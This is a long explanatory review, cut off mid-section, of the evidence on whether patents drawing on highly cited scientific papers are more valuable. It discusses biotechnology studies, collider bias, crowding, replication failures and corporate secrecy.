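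Sale prices would be better evidence than either measure, but few are public. Poege and colleagues mention a study by Fischer and Leidinger of patents auctioned between 2006 and 2009, which found only a weak and uncertain relationship between a patent's price and its number of references to papers and other technical literature. Most of those patents covered information technology, where science seems to matter less, and the study did not consider how good the papers were. Poege and colleagues also cite Suzuki, who found that patents with scientific references had clearly more technological value but slightly less commercial value.

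Patents with better science are worth more on average by both share-price and survey measures, but neither measure is good enough to show how much more, and the "twice as valuable" finding is about citations.

### Is using science at all worth more than using none?

*Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2024) used Kogan and colleagues' share-price values for 1.2 million US patents from 1980 to 2010 to compare patents that cite at least one scientific paper with patents that cite none. About a fifth cited a paper. Within the same firm, those patents were worth between 5.0% and 18.3% more than the others.

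Krieger and colleagues made a different comparison from Poege and colleagues. They measured the premium for patents that rely on science over patents that don't, and they counted a patent as science-based whether it referred to an obscure paper with two citations or a classic with 2,000. Their result therefore can't show that excellent science is worth more than mediocre science. Poege and colleagues found that patents that refer to little-cited papers do no better than patents that refer to none, which suggests that the better papers may account for most of the premium.

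The range from 5.0% to 18.3% arises because the share-price method gives the same value to every patent a firm receives on a given day. In 1994, for example, IBM received two patents in the same technology class on the same day. The first referred to scientific work and later received 35 citations. The second did not, and received three. Both are valued at $4.53 million in the data.

Dividing a firm's share-price gain equally among the patents it receives on the same day makes patents that cite papers look closer in value to those that don't than they really are. This is a serious problem because 82% of the patents that cite papers came out on the same day as a patent from the same firm that cites none. Equal division probably also helps explain why Poege and colleagues found so little difference in share-price value within firms.

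Krieger and colleagues solved this by comparing weeks instead of patents. Suppose a firm receives four patents in one week, one of which refers to papers, and their average value is $10.25 million. In another week it receives four patents, three of which refer to papers, and their average value is $10.75 million. If nothing else differs, these averages imply that patents without papers are worth $10 million and patents with papers are worth $11 million, a 10% premium.

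If the equal shares are correct, the premium within firms is 5.0%. Comparing weeks gives 14.0% if every week counts equally, and 18.3% if weeks with more patents count more. Krieger and colleagues prefer the 18.3% figure, but it is the least precise, with a plausible range from −1% to 38%. The 5.0% figure is also only borderline statistically significant. But across 24 reasonable versions of the analysis, the median premium was 10.7%, and 22 of the estimates were statistically significant. A premium of around 10% is therefore a fair summary, or about $1 million extra for a patent worth $10 million.

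The gap in citations was again much larger than the gap in monetary value. Within the same firm, patents that cite papers received 49% more citations from other patents than those that don't. They were also 43% more likely to end up in court, which suggests they were valuable, since firms rarely pay for a lawsuit over a worthless patent.

Many patents also benefit from science indirectly, by building on another patent that cites a paper. When Krieger and colleagues compared the science-based patents only with patents three citation links further from science, the premium within firms roughly doubled, to between 9.0% and 33.5%.

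The premium also depends on the firm. Krieger and colleagues identified 107 companies that regularly did in-house research, defined as having at least 25 patents that cite papers by the patent's inventors or the company's scientists. At these companies, patents that cite papers were worth about 45% more than patents that don't. At the other companies, they were worth about 12% less, although that figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The pattern was almost the same for patents that cite only other people's papers, so companies that do their own research also seem to gain more from research done elsewhere.

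These last figures come from comparisons between companies, and companies with research laboratories differ from others in many ways, including that they are usually large. The comparisons therefore don't establish that any firm could earn 45% more by opening a laboratory.

### What happens in biotechnology?

The large studies combine patents on drugs with patents on engines and computer chips, so their averages might not apply to biotechnology, the industry that Gittelman and Kogut studied. In *Two tales of science technology linkage*, Wang and Verberne (2021) used 33,337 US biotechnology patents granted between 2006 and 2010 to test whether patents that refer to more highly cited papers are more valuable.

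They found that patents that refer to more highly cited papers had a higher share-price value but did not receive significantly more patent citations. This is the reverse of the data on all technologies, where there was a clear difference in patent citations but not in share-price value.

Another difference is that Poege and colleagues used the references on a patent's front page or in the patent office's search report, while Wang and Verberne used those in the patent's text. They trained a language model to find these references because they appear in the middle of sentences and often lack a title.

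The two lists had little in common. The patents contained about 861,000 references in the text and 638,000 on the front page, but only 173,000 appeared in both places. Highly cited papers in the text were more likely to appear on the front page as well. When Wang and Verberne repeated their analysis with the front-page references, the results were substantially different.

It's therefore hard to tell how much of the disagreement with Poege and colleagues comes from biotechnology and how much from the choice of references. Several studies suggest that references in a patent's text are a better record of what inventors used than those on its front page. If so, the front-page results may partly reflect how applicants and examiners choose papers to list, since examiners and attorneys may be more likely to know about a famous paper.

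Neither result supports the idea that scientists and inventors want opposite things. *Tracing science-technology-linkages through patent in-text references*, a plain-language account of the study on Leiden Madtrics, reports neither a positive nor a negative link between scientific citations and patent citations. It concludes that science and technology may have different standards but "are not at war with each other". The absence of a clear link fits Gittelman and Kogut's original prediction better than it fits the negative link they found.

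Wang, Verberne and colleagues (2023), in *Linking patents to scientific publications through in-text reference mining*, have since applied an improved version of their method to US and European patents in every field, granted between 1990 and 2022. They matched 11 million references in the text of US patents, and 2.8 million in European patents, to scientific papers. With these data, researchers should soon be able to settle the question of references by repeating Poege and colleagues' comparison with in-text references, which inventors are more likely to have chosen themselves.

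## How can the biotechnology result and the larger studies both be true?

Gittelman and Kogut rated each firm by the papers its own scientists had written, while Poege and colleagues rated each patent by the papers it refers to, whoever wrote them. The two main results don't strictly contradict each other, because inventors could do better when they build on excellent science even if firms with admired scientists do worse than their rivals. But Gittelman and Kogut also traced patents back to individual papers. In one of their two samples, the patents that drew on highly cited papers had 56% fewer citations, which is harder to reconcile with the larger studies.

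### Whose papers count?

Suppose a firm's own papers average 80 citations. The firm patents a diagnostic test, and the patent refers to 25 papers, the most cited of which is a university paper with 600 citations. Gittelman and Kogut's main test would give this patent a score of 80, while Poege and colleagues would give it 600. A rival whose own papers average 5 citations could patent a similar test, with the same university paper as its most cited reference. The rival's patent would score 5 on Gittelman and Kogut's measure and 600 on Poege and colleagues'.

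Biotechnology patents draw mostly on papers from outside the firm. In *Academic knowledge quality differentials and the quality of firm innovation*, Zahringer, Kolympiris and Kalaitzandonakes (2017) studied 434 American life-science firms, most of them young, that had won federal small-business grants. The firms' 8,908 patents cited an average of 25 journal articles each, and the researchers estimated that at most 7.6% of these came from the firm itself. The estimate assumes that each of the firms' articles is cited only once, so the true share could be higher. But they also checked more than 600 patents by hand, and the firm's own articles never made up over 10% of those cited. In *An analysis of the evolution of science-technology linkage in biomedicine*, Ke (2019) similarly found that for most companies, over half of the papers their patents cite came from public research.

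A firm's own papers are therefore a small part of the science behind its patents, and their average citation count is a poor guide to the rest. This could easily explain why Gittelman and Kogut found no positive link. It doesn't explain a negative link, unless something about highly cited in-house work makes patents less valuable, such as the distant and eminent co-authors that Gittelman later studied. There is a hint of this in the larger data. Poege and colleagues found that patents received fewer citations when their best reference was to the inventors' or applicant's own paper, except at the very top of the science-quality ranking.

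The matched-sample test is closer to the later design because it also compares patents by the papers they cite. If the difference in units fully explained the conflicting results, both samples should have shown a clear advantage for the highly cited papers. One showed a large disadvantage, and the other an advantage of about 12% that could easily be due to chance.

Poege and colleagues score a patent by its best reference, whereas in the matched samples a patent belongs to the control group because it refers to a control paper, and it may also refer to a famous paper. This overlap could be common if patents list a couple of dozen articles. It would make the groups more alike and normally pull the estimate towards zero, but it would not turn a positive link into a strongly negative one.

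### More patents, with fewer citations each

In the first matched sample, patents drawing on highly cited papers received about 0.44 times as many citations each as patents drawing on the control papers, since the coefficient was −0.81 and exp(−0.81) ≈ 0.44. But there were 232 of them and only 44 control patents. By this estimate, they would have received about 2.3 times as many citations in total (232 × 0.44 / 44 ≈ 2.3).

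This figure is rough because 0.44 is not the ratio of the raw averages. The regression adjusts for other factors and covers only 229 patents, although the two groups total 276. The same calculation for the second sample gives a ratio of about 3.7. The two samples give different results for the average patent, but in both, the highly cited papers led to more patent citations overall.

A government that funds research should care about the total value of the inventions a discovery leads to, because ten modest inventions may do more good than two better ones. A firm deciding whether to build on a famous paper should care more about how valuable its own patent is likely to be.

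Crowding could produce this combination of a higher total and a lower average. Suppose an obscure paper leads to two patents with 10 citations each. A famous paper leads to two excellent patents with 15 citations each, and then eight other firms each patent a minor variation that gets 2 citations. The famous paper's patents have more citations in total (46 versus 20) but fewer on average (4.6 versus 10), even though the two best inventions came from the famous paper.

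The larger studies give this idea mixed support. Poege and colleagues found that patents filed soon after the best paper they cited came out received more citations than patents filed long afterwards, as we would expect if early inventors take the best applications. But over 20 patents draw on each of the most highly cited papers in their data, and such patents still do better on average. A crowded area also produces more later patents, which can raise the citation counts of all the earlier ones. So crowding doesn't generally reverse the link between highly cited papers and valuable patents, though it might have done so around a few discoveries in early biotechnology.

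Crowding may affect a patent's monetary value more than its citations, since ten firms with variations on one test compete for the same customers. Schaper and colleagues studied biomedical patents that were the first to cite a new article in a top journal. Being first made no difference to how many citations a patent received, but it was associated with higher private value.

### How looking only at patents can mislead

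Scientific interest and usefulness can also be negatively linked among patents when they are unrelated among the ideas behind them. Suppose each of a firm's ideas has a score of 0, 1 or 2 for scientific interest and another for usefulness, and all nine combinations are equally common. Usefulness then averages 1 at every level of interest. If the firm patents only ideas whose two scores add up to 3 or more, three combinations remain. Among these, usefulness is 2 when interest is 1 but averages 1.5 when interest is 2.

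| Scientific interest | Usefulness of patented ideas | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None patented | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 |

Less interesting ideas had to be very useful to get a patent at all. That is the only reason more interesting science appears to lead to less useful inventions when we look only at patents. Statisticians call this *collider bias*.

The bias arises only if scientific interest helps an idea get patented. If the firm ignored interest and patented every idea with a usefulness of 1 or 2, average usefulness would be 1.5 at every level of interest, and no false link would appear. In a small firm run by scientists, interest probably did affect which ideas were patented. The founders might have pushed the projects they found most exciting, or patented a celebrated discovery partly to impress investors.

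The bias in the matched samples could arise because inventors, attorneys and examiners all know about famous papers, so even the patent on a weak invention may cite one. When a patent cites an obscure paper, it is more likely that someone needed the paper. Highly cited papers appeared in far more patents, 232 compared with 44, which fits this account.

But Poege and colleagues also looked only at patented inventions, and they found a positive link. Patents almost never refer to the least cited papers. If this bias is strong, the few patents that do should be unusually good, but they were about as influential as patents that refer to no papers at all. Either the bias is weak across technology as a whole, or a real positive link outweighs it, in which case the later estimates are too low. For the bias to explain the 2003 result, we would need a reason why it was so much stronger in small biotechnology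 firms.

One possible reason is that investors influence which firms survive. They might have backed some firms for their eminent scientists and others for their promising patents, while firms with neither failed to raise money. The surviving firms with unremarkable papers would then tend to have good patents. But this would be a lasting difference between firms, and comparing each firm only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences, hardly changed the 2003 estimate, although it made the estimate much less precise.

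### Period, industry and sample size

The time period probably doesn't explain the difference. The 116 firms' patents date from 1992 to 1995, when the link in the larger data was growing, and it weakened only after 2000. Patents did cite far fewer papers in the 1990s. Ke found that references from life-science patents to biomedical papers doubled every 2.9 years over a long period, or grew roughly elevenfold per decade. But if patents cited fewer papers, each one was probably more likely to matter to the invention, which makes the negative result from the 1990s more puzzling.

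The difference in industry explains a little more of the disagreement. The link between highly cited papers and valuable patents is weaker in biology and medicine than in chemistry or physics, and Wang and Verberne found no significant link for biotechnology patents when they used the references in the patents' text. But Schaper and colleagues studied biomedical patents from 1980 to 2009, which includes the years the 2003 study covered, and found a positive link between reliance on recent top science and later patent citations.

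Schaper and colleagues' raw averages show a negative link, which became positive when they compared patents within the same technology class and year. Patents that referred to a recent article in a top general journal received 14.5 citations on average, compared with 17.3 for all the patents in the sample. But 9% of them were among the most cited patents of their class and year, compared with 7% of all patents. Schaper and colleagues had 237,345 patents to compare. Gittelman and Kogut had 229, too few for such fine comparisons, so part of their negative estimate might come from the mix of technologies in the two groups.

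Chance may well explain the gap in the same test, since a few very highly cited patents among the 44 controls could produce it. The main test is less sensitive to any one patent because it used about 1,200. But its predictor is measured for each firm rather than each patent, so the test contains far fewer than 1,200 independent comparisons. The published standard error is correct only if it accounts for this.

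Differences in how long researchers counted citations probably matter less. Poege and colleagues counted patent citations for five years and Schaper and colleagues for ten, and both found a positive link. Poege and colleagues counted paper citations for only three years to avoid a spurious positive link, so a longer count wouldn't explain a negative link.

The choice of value measure can't explain the conflict either, because both main results are about patent citations. But it does affect how much we can infer from either result about commercial success. A drug company can depend on one or two products, and the science behind products may differ from the science that patents usually cite. Ke found that life-science patents mainly cite basic research, but a significant share of the papers behind patents on approved drugs is clinical research (research with patients).

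### What did later studies of biotechnology firms find?

The study by Zahringer and colleagues comes closest to repeating the 2003 test, with nearly four times as many firms and seven times as many patents. One of its control variables is the average number of citations to the articles that each firm's employees wrote. Contrary to Gittelman and Kogut's result, firms with more highly cited articles had more highly cited patents, while publishing more articles made no such difference. The study was mainly about something else, so this result deserves less weight than a main test would. But it makes it much harder to believe in a general rule that highly cited papers go with weak patents.

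Their main question was whether firms gain from using better academic science. They divided the number of citations each patent received by the average for patents granted in the same year, so the average score was 1. Each additional article in a patent's references was associated with a score about 0.004 higher, or about 0.1 higher for 25 articles. Patents that referred to articles in higher-impact journals also scored higher, but only at firms that did basic research themselves.

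To measure basic research, they rated the text of each firm's articles on a scale from 1, for applied technology, to 4, for basic science. Most firms had no articles and got a 0, so the contrast is largely between firms that publish and firms that don't. Doing science in-house may help a firm understand and use the best work from elsewhere, as Krieger and colleagues' results for companies with research laboratories also suggest. If so, the benefit might come mostly from having active scientists at all. Gittelman and Kogut's firms had published about 60 papers each on average, so most could probably do this already, and having more famous papers might have added little.

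One result in the biotechnology study is hard to reconcile with the larger studies. When Zahringer and colleagues measured quality by the citations to each article instead of the journal's impact factor, the advantage for firms with basic research disappeared. Poege and colleagues also used citations to individual papers, but they found a link. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Zahringer and colleagues averaged over all of a patent's references, while Poege and colleagues used only the best one and showed that averaging weakens the link. Averaging can't be the full explanation, though, because a patent-wide measure of journal quality did show a difference.

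Patents that a firm owned jointly with a university were cited less often than its other patents. This fits the suggestion that working with academics can raise a firm's scientific reputation without improving its inventions much.

Other researchers have confirmed the 2003 finding about people who both publish and invent. Subramanian, Lim and Soh (2013), in *When birds of a feather don’t flock together*, followed 222 biotechnology firms from 1990 to 2000 and found that these "bridging scientists" improved a firm's patent performance more than its other scientists did. They divided bridging scientists into "Pasteur" types, who lean towards fundamental research, and "Edison" types, who lean away from it. University partnerships improved patent performance more at firms with Edison types. Pasteur types and university partnerships were substitutes, presumably because these scientists already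 gave the firm much of what a university would. The abstract doesn't report whether more admired papers went with better patents, so the study is stronger evidence for the value of scientists in invention than for the value of fame.

Two studies measure a firm's success by its drugs in development instead of by citations to its patents. This measure makes sense for young firms because a drug takes many years to reach the market but can be worth a great deal before then. In 2011, the drug company Gilead agreed to pay $11 billion for Pharmasset, essentially to get a hepatitis C drug that was in the middle stage of human trials.

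Jong and Slavova (2014), in *When publications lead to products*, studied 160 British firms that were developing treatments between 1998 and 2009. Firms that published more research, and higher-quality research, had more new products in development, and the link was stronger for radical innovations than for incremental ones. In *University alliances and firm exploratory innovation* (Slavova and Jong, 2021), the same researchers counted the drug candidates that 220 American firms moved into preclinical testing, the stage before trials in people, from 2003 to 2010. The average firm had about one a year.

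Slavova and Jong's later study counts papers without measuring their quality. A firm with 25 more papers over three years (one standard deviation) had about 16% more new candidates the following year. The link was clear for diseases the firm had recently worked on, but not for diseases that were new to it. When they compared each firm only with itself, the difference fell to about 5% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Firms that publish a lot may be better at developing drugs for other reasons, such as better managers. *Why do firms publish* (2022) cites the British study as evidence that publishing has a positive impact on innovation, a stronger conclusion than a comparison between firms can support.

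A drug that enters testing may still fail. *The impact of external innovation on new drug approvals* (2021) looked at drugs from 13 large companies that American regulators approved between 2006 and 2016, and found a reasonable correlation between the number of papers published before approval and the number of approvals. But a drug that survives several rounds of trials gives researchers more to write about, so success in trials may lead to more papers. Cancer drugs had unusually many papers for each approval, as we would expect if scientific interest in a field can outpace its products. The analysis counted papers and did not measure how other scientists rated them.

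None of these studies provides evidence that admired science conflicts with useful invention. They find fairly consistently that publishing and product development go together, but only the British study and one control variable in the American patent study link the quality of a firm's own papers to better results. The negative coefficient from 2003 now looks specific to that sample or model.

### Which data would decide?

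The 2003 patents have all expired, so researchers could now collect their full citation and renewal histories. They could then run one regression that includes both the average citations of each firm's papers and the citations of each patent's most-cited reference. If the difference in units explains the conflict, patents with more highly cited references should do better, even if the coefficient on the firm average is still zero or negative. If more highly cited references also go with weaker patents, researchers could repeat the analysis on every biotechnology patent from the same years. A positive result would mean that the 116 firms were unusual or that the original result was due to chance.

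Researchers could test for crowding by listing the patents that cite each paper in the order firms filed them. If crowding is occurring, the first few patents from a famous paper should do at least as well as those from an obscure paper, and the average should fall as more firms file patents.

Collider bias is the hardest explanation to test because testing it requires data on ideas that nobody patented. Many companies and universities keep *invention disclosures*, the internal forms on which researchers report a possible invention before anyone decides whether to apply for a patent. A study could match these forms to papers and have independent experts rate each idea's usefulness without knowing what became of it. If usefulness and paper citations are unrelated across all the disclosures but negatively related among the patented ones, the bias is real.

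Sometimes two teams publish the same discovery at nearly the same time, and one paper becomes much better known. The science is the same, so if patents mostly cite the better-known paper, fame partly determines which papers they cite. Researchers could use such pairs to estimate how often patents cite a paper only because it is famous.

The best records for measuring commercial value would connect patents to products. American regulators publish lists of patents covering many approved drugs, and companies report the sales of their main products. Combining these with the papers behind each patent would show whether highly cited papers lead to drugs that earn more. The sample would be small and would leave out every drug that failed, so researchers would also need the development records of abandoned drugs.

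## Why do scientists and markets reward different work?

Most of the evidence suggests that scientists and inventors often like the same research. Gittelman and Kogut thought the two groups wanted different ideas, and there is good reason to expect this, because science rewards people with credit and markets reward them with money. But different rewards need not conflict, and crowding, collider bias or a small sample could have produced the 2003 result even if scientists and inventors wanted exactly the same ideas.

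### Credit and ownership

A scientific finding can cost millions to make and almost nothing to copy, and any number of people can use it at once. Economists call this a *public good*. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, argued that scientists treat knowledge as a public good, while technologists care about the income its owners can draw from it. They returned to the subject in *Toward a new economics of science* (1994). The argument has five steps:

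1. A discoverer can't charge everyone who uses a finding, so the scientific community pays with credit instead.
2. Most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first, so scientists have to disclose a finding to be rewarded for it.
3. Scientists cite findings they can build on, so the most widely useful findings earn the most credit.
4. A firm profits from a finding only if customers want the product, the technology works at a reasonable cost, and the firm can stop rivals from copying it.
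5. A finding that everyone can use may therefore earn a great deal of credit and profit no single firm.

Suppose a laboratory discovers that cells survive freezing better if they cool slowly. Fifty firms each save $2 million a year, but competition soon forces them to pass the savings on to customers. Another laboratory designs a cooling container that one firm patents, and the firm earns $5 million a year from it. The first finding is worth $100 million a year to society and will be cited more, but a firm would rather own the second because it can keep the earnings.

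The sociologist Robert Merton made the first part of this argument in 1957, when he wrote that recognition is the only property right scientists keep in their discoveries. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much of that recognition depends on being first. They studied researchers who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit the results in a shared database, which hides them until publication. In its records, they found 1,611 races in which teams had independently solved the same structure at nearly the same time. Papers that came second received 21% fewer citations than those that came first, or about 44% of the pair's total.

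Scientists do get more credit for publishing first, but those who publish second still get a good deal. The 822 scientists Hill and Stein surveyed expected a larger penalty than they actually face, predicting 59% fewer citations for the second paper. A drug company has less reason to care which paper came first, and might even value the second more than other scientists do, because it confirms the first.

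Credit also depends on who makes the discovery. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one to a discovery received 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. A firm that uses reputation as a guide may therefore overlook good work.

The evidence on ownership is less direct but fits the theory. In the data behind *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, patents refer to 14% of the papers in biotechnology journals and to under 2% of those in general medicine and general surgery. A better way to close a wound could help millions of patients, but its inventor can't easily stop other surgeons from using it. Since 1996, American law has protected doctors from most lawsuits over patented surgical procedures.

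The theory could explain why patents that draw on excellent science have a large lead in citations but a much smaller one in share-price value, since the owner can't capture everything that later inventors gain. Errors in the share-price measure could also produce this gap. The theory gives no reason to expect a negative link among patents, because a firm with a patent has already found something it can own.

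### Do inventors avoid basic and novel research?

A simple version of the "conflicting logics" idea is that scientists admire basic research and new ideas, while inventors want familiar work that is close to a product. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2020) tested this with 3.7 million papers from 1980 to 1999 and the US patents granted up to 2012.

Ke classified the papers by the subject headings that librarians at the National Library of Medicine gave them. Papers with headings only for humans counted as clinical, those with headings only for cells or animals counted as highly basic, and those with both counted as moderately basic. A paper counted as novel if it combined two headings that no earlier paper had combined, and as highly novel if its share of new combinations was in the top 5% for its field and year.

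| Type of paper | Share with a reference from any patent | Average number of patents, if any | Average years to the first patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 4.5% | 3.6 | 10.5 |
| Moderately basic | 18.8% | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Highly basic | 13.8% | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| Not novel | 7.9% | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| Moderately novel | 13.5% | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Highly novel | 14.0% | 5.3 | 9.4 |

These raw figures could reflect differences between fields, so Ke compared papers from the same field and year and adjusted for their scientific citations, their journal's prestige and several other features. Moderately basic papers had 147% higher odds than clinical ones of being cited by any patent, which would raise a 4.5% chance to about 10%. Among papers cited by at least one patent, moderately basic ones were cited by 14.9% more patents than clinical ones, and highly basic ones by 11.8% more. Highly novel papers were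 cited by 13.5% more patents than papers with no new combinations.

As in the larger studies, papers with more scientific citations were more likely to appear in a patent. In the same model, a paper with twice as many citations had about 68% higher odds.

The papers most likely to appear in patents combined research on people with research on cells or animals. Ke connects this with Gittelman's later argument that basic research has to be embedded in clinical science to explain the biology of disease. The finding also fits evidence that inventors who do science themselves have more influential patents. The useful distinction may be between research that connects biology to patients and research that studies only one of them.

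Scientists often take longer to recognize novel papers, but highly novel papers received their first patent citation about half a year sooner than others, after adjustments. Ke suggests that novel papers cover less popular topics and so face less competition for inventors' attention.

These results are based on how many patents cite a paper, so they don't show that basic or novel research leads to more profitable inventions. The papers behind approved drugs include more clinical research than the papers behind patents in general. Part of the reason fewer patents cite clinical papers may also be that some clinical findings are hard to own. A trial showing that a cheap old drug treats a second disease, for example, could be very valuable to patients but leave a firm with little to patent.

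### Slow uptake by inventors

Inventors may value the same discoveries as scientists but need longer to use them. A biologist can build on the discovery of a new molecule within months, but a firm may first need a way to make the molecule in bulk, a disease to treat with it and evidence that it is safe. If we compare scientists' esteem for a discovery with its commercial use too soon, the two will seem unrelated.

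*Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, an earlier study by Ke, followed about 853,000 papers that had been cited in patents. Almost all of them were cited by another paper within five years, but only 30% had been cited in a patent by then. The typical paper's yearly citations peaked after four years in other papers and after eight in patents. Ke dated each patent by its grant, which often takes several years, so these figures overstate how long inventors took to cite the papers.

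Of the top 1% of papers by number of patents, 18% were also in the top 1% by scientific citations. This overlap is small, but it is 18 times what we would expect by chance.

Ke also looked for "sleeping beauties", papers that almost nobody used for years before many people did. Only 5% of the top 1% of sleeping beauties in patents were also in the top 1% in science. The individual papers suggest a more mundane reason for this small overlap than inventors finding value in work that scientists have forgotten.

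Seven of the ten most extreme cases are papers published between 1992 and 1995 that measured the activity of particular genes or proteins in tissues as varied as ovarian tumours, cow retinas and fish. Each is cited in 294 to 325 patents. It is more likely that one applicant attached the same list of references to several hundred related patents than that hundreds of inventors found all seven papers independently.

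The most extreme case is a 1982 paper showing that changing one amino acid, a building block of proteins, can alter what an antibody binds to. It has been cited in 1,180 patents but only 96 scientific papers, probably because patent examiners can use such a result to argue that a patent on one antibody shouldn't cover every variant of it. A 1983 paper on washing leg ulcers, cited in 131 patents and 16 scientific papers, looks more like neglected research that inventors later found useful.

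Delay could still explain part of what Gittelman and Kogut found. The patents they studied came out only a few years after the papers, which means many inventions based on the best papers would have come too late to be counted. This would hide a positive link between the best papers and valuable inventions, but it wouldn't create a negative one.

### Are admired findings less reliable?

A firm can't sell a drug based on a fluke result, but scientists may cite the result for years before anyone finds out. Surprising results attract attention, and they are more likely to be wrong. Suppose researchers test 100 surprising ideas, of which 10 are true, with experiments that detect 80% of true effects and give a false positive for 5% of false ideas. They will find 8 true effects and 4.5 false ones, so 36% of their positive results are wrong. If 50 of the 100 ideas had been true, only about 6% of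 the positive results would be wrong.

Drug companies have tried to repeat admired findings before investing in them. *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) reported that scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen tried to confirm 53 landmark papers over ten years and succeeded with only six. When an attempt failed, they tried to contact the original authors, exchanged materials with them and sometimes repeated the experiment in the authors' laboratory. A team at Bayer reported in 2011 that it could validate only about 25% of published studies well enough to continue its projects.

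These were demanding tests. Amgen had deliberately picked papers that described something completely new, and it counted a finding as reproduced only if it was robust enough to support a drug programme. A result that held in one type of cell but not in others would fail, even if the paper was accurate.

Begley and Ellis also compared the papers' citations. The impact factor in the table is the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles.

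| Journal impact factor | Papers tested | Average citations, not reproduced | Average citations, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 | 21 | 248 | 231 |
| 5 to 19 | 32 | 169 | 13 |

The second row is only weak evidence that unreliable papers are cited more. Amgen reproduced just six papers in total, and the published averages and ranges imply that the average of 13 citations comes from only two or three of them. The average of 169 includes one paper with 1,909 citations and would be under 110 without it. In the top journals, the difference was small.

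A more open project repeated experiments from prominent cancer papers published between 2010 and 2012. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared 158 effects with the originals. Where the original effect was positive, the median effect in the repeated experiments was 85% smaller. Using five measures of success, the team judged that 46% of the effects they could assess had replicated. The rate for positive effects was 40%.

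The project had planned 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the data needed to calculate the original effect size were public for only four of the 193 experiments. A firm that wanted to build on these papers would have faced the same obstacles, even where the findings were correct.

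All of these projects chose prominent papers, so their low success rates don't show that admired research is less reliable than ordinary research. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) tests that claim by comparing the citations of papers that replicated with those of papers that didn't, using 80 papers from psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Those that failed to replicate had 153 more citations on average, or about 16 more per year. Only 12% of the later papers that cited a failed finding acknowledged the failure.

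Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may demand less proof when a result is interesting. Experts who bet on which papers would replicate were fairly accurate, so reviewers could probably have spotted some of the weak ones. But interesting results could also be both less reliable and more cited even if reviewers held every paper to the same standard.

Carol Ting questions the finding in a 2024 blog post, also titled *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*. She objects to sorting papers into two groups by a single replication attempt, since the next attempt might succeed. The results also depend heavily on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 definitions to one large set of replications and got success rates from 29% to 75%.

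Arslan (2019), in *Revised*, found no link between replication and citations in about 100 psychology papers, and *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also reports that citations don't predict replicability in psychology. Studies also disagree about whether scientists correct themselves by citing a paper less after it fails to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no change in citations, but Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, estimated an average fall of 14% across 228 papers.

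Citations seem to be a poor guide to reliability, but we don't know whether highly cited papers are less reliable than others. Most direct comparisons come from the social sciences. For biotechnology, we have little more than the six papers that Amgen reproduced.

Unreliable science also seems a better explanation for failed drugs than for weak patents. An inventor can patent a promising molecule long before anyone knows whether it helps patients, and other inventors may cite the patent either way. If a famous cancer paper is wrong, the patents based on it could still be cited often even if every resulting drug fails in trials. Highly cited papers would then lead to influential patents but unprofitable products, whereas Gittelman and Kogut found that such papers led to less influential patents.

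Firms also have reason not to reject every doubtful finding. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, point out that we don't know how often early research wrongly discards treatments that would have worked. A company that drops a project after one failed replication may avoid an expensive trial or lose a good drug.

### What firms keep secret

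The papers that a firm publishes may not be representative of its science. In most countries, inventors who publish before filing for a patent lose the right to one, and the United States gives them only a year after publication to file. A firm with a valuable result therefore has good reason to delay publishing until it has filed. Until late 2000, US patent applications also stayed secret until grant, a rule that covered all the patents in the 2003 study.

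Firms never publish some of their results. A patent has to describe the invention and usually lasts 20 years from filing, while a firm can keep a manufacturing process secret until rivals work it out. Biotechnology products often depend on manufacturing details, such as the exact conditions in which cells grow. AI companies also keep some of their research private.

Secrecy could produce a negative link between citations and patent value. Suppose two firms each make five discoveries that would receive 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 citations if published, and the last two are the most valuable commercially. The first firm publishes everything immediately, so its papers average 30 citations, but it loses some of its patent rights. The second holds back its two best results until it has strong patents, so its published papers average 20 citations in the meantime. The first firm has more citations per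 paper but less valuable patents, even though both firms made equally good discoveries and the most citable ones were the most valuable.

It is hard to know how often this happens, because outsiders can't count results that a firm never published. There is some indirect evidence from drug companies, which have been secretive even about other people's research. Errington and colleagues note that Amgen and Bayer revealed very little about the studies that had failed, because of commercial concerns. David argues in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”* that science progresses when scientists disclose findings quickly so that others can confirm or discard them. When a firm learns that a famous result doesn't hold up and says nothing, other scientists may keep citing it and rivals may keep spending money on it.

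Universities are not fully open either. About 80% of the structural biologists that Hill and Stein surveyed said they rarely or never share a draft before a journal publishes it. They fear a competitor will publish first. Competition for credit can therefore encourage secrecy before publication, although it also forces scientists to disclose their work eventually.

There are two reasons to doubt that secrecy explains much of the 2003 result. Once a firm has filed for a patent, it can safely publish the same work, and the firms in the study published a great deal. Firm fixed effects should also have removed any lasting differences in secrecy between firms, and the estimate was still negative with them included, though imprecise.

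### Monoclonal antibodies and the polymerase chain reaction

Two famous discoveries show how much depends on ownership. In 1975, Georges Köhler and César Milstein, at the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, England, fused antibody-producing mouse cells with cancer cells that could divide indefinitely. Each resulting cell line could produce an endless supply of a single antibody, known as a *monoclonal antibody*. Because an antibody binds to a particular target, researchers could now make one to find or block almost any molecule they chose.

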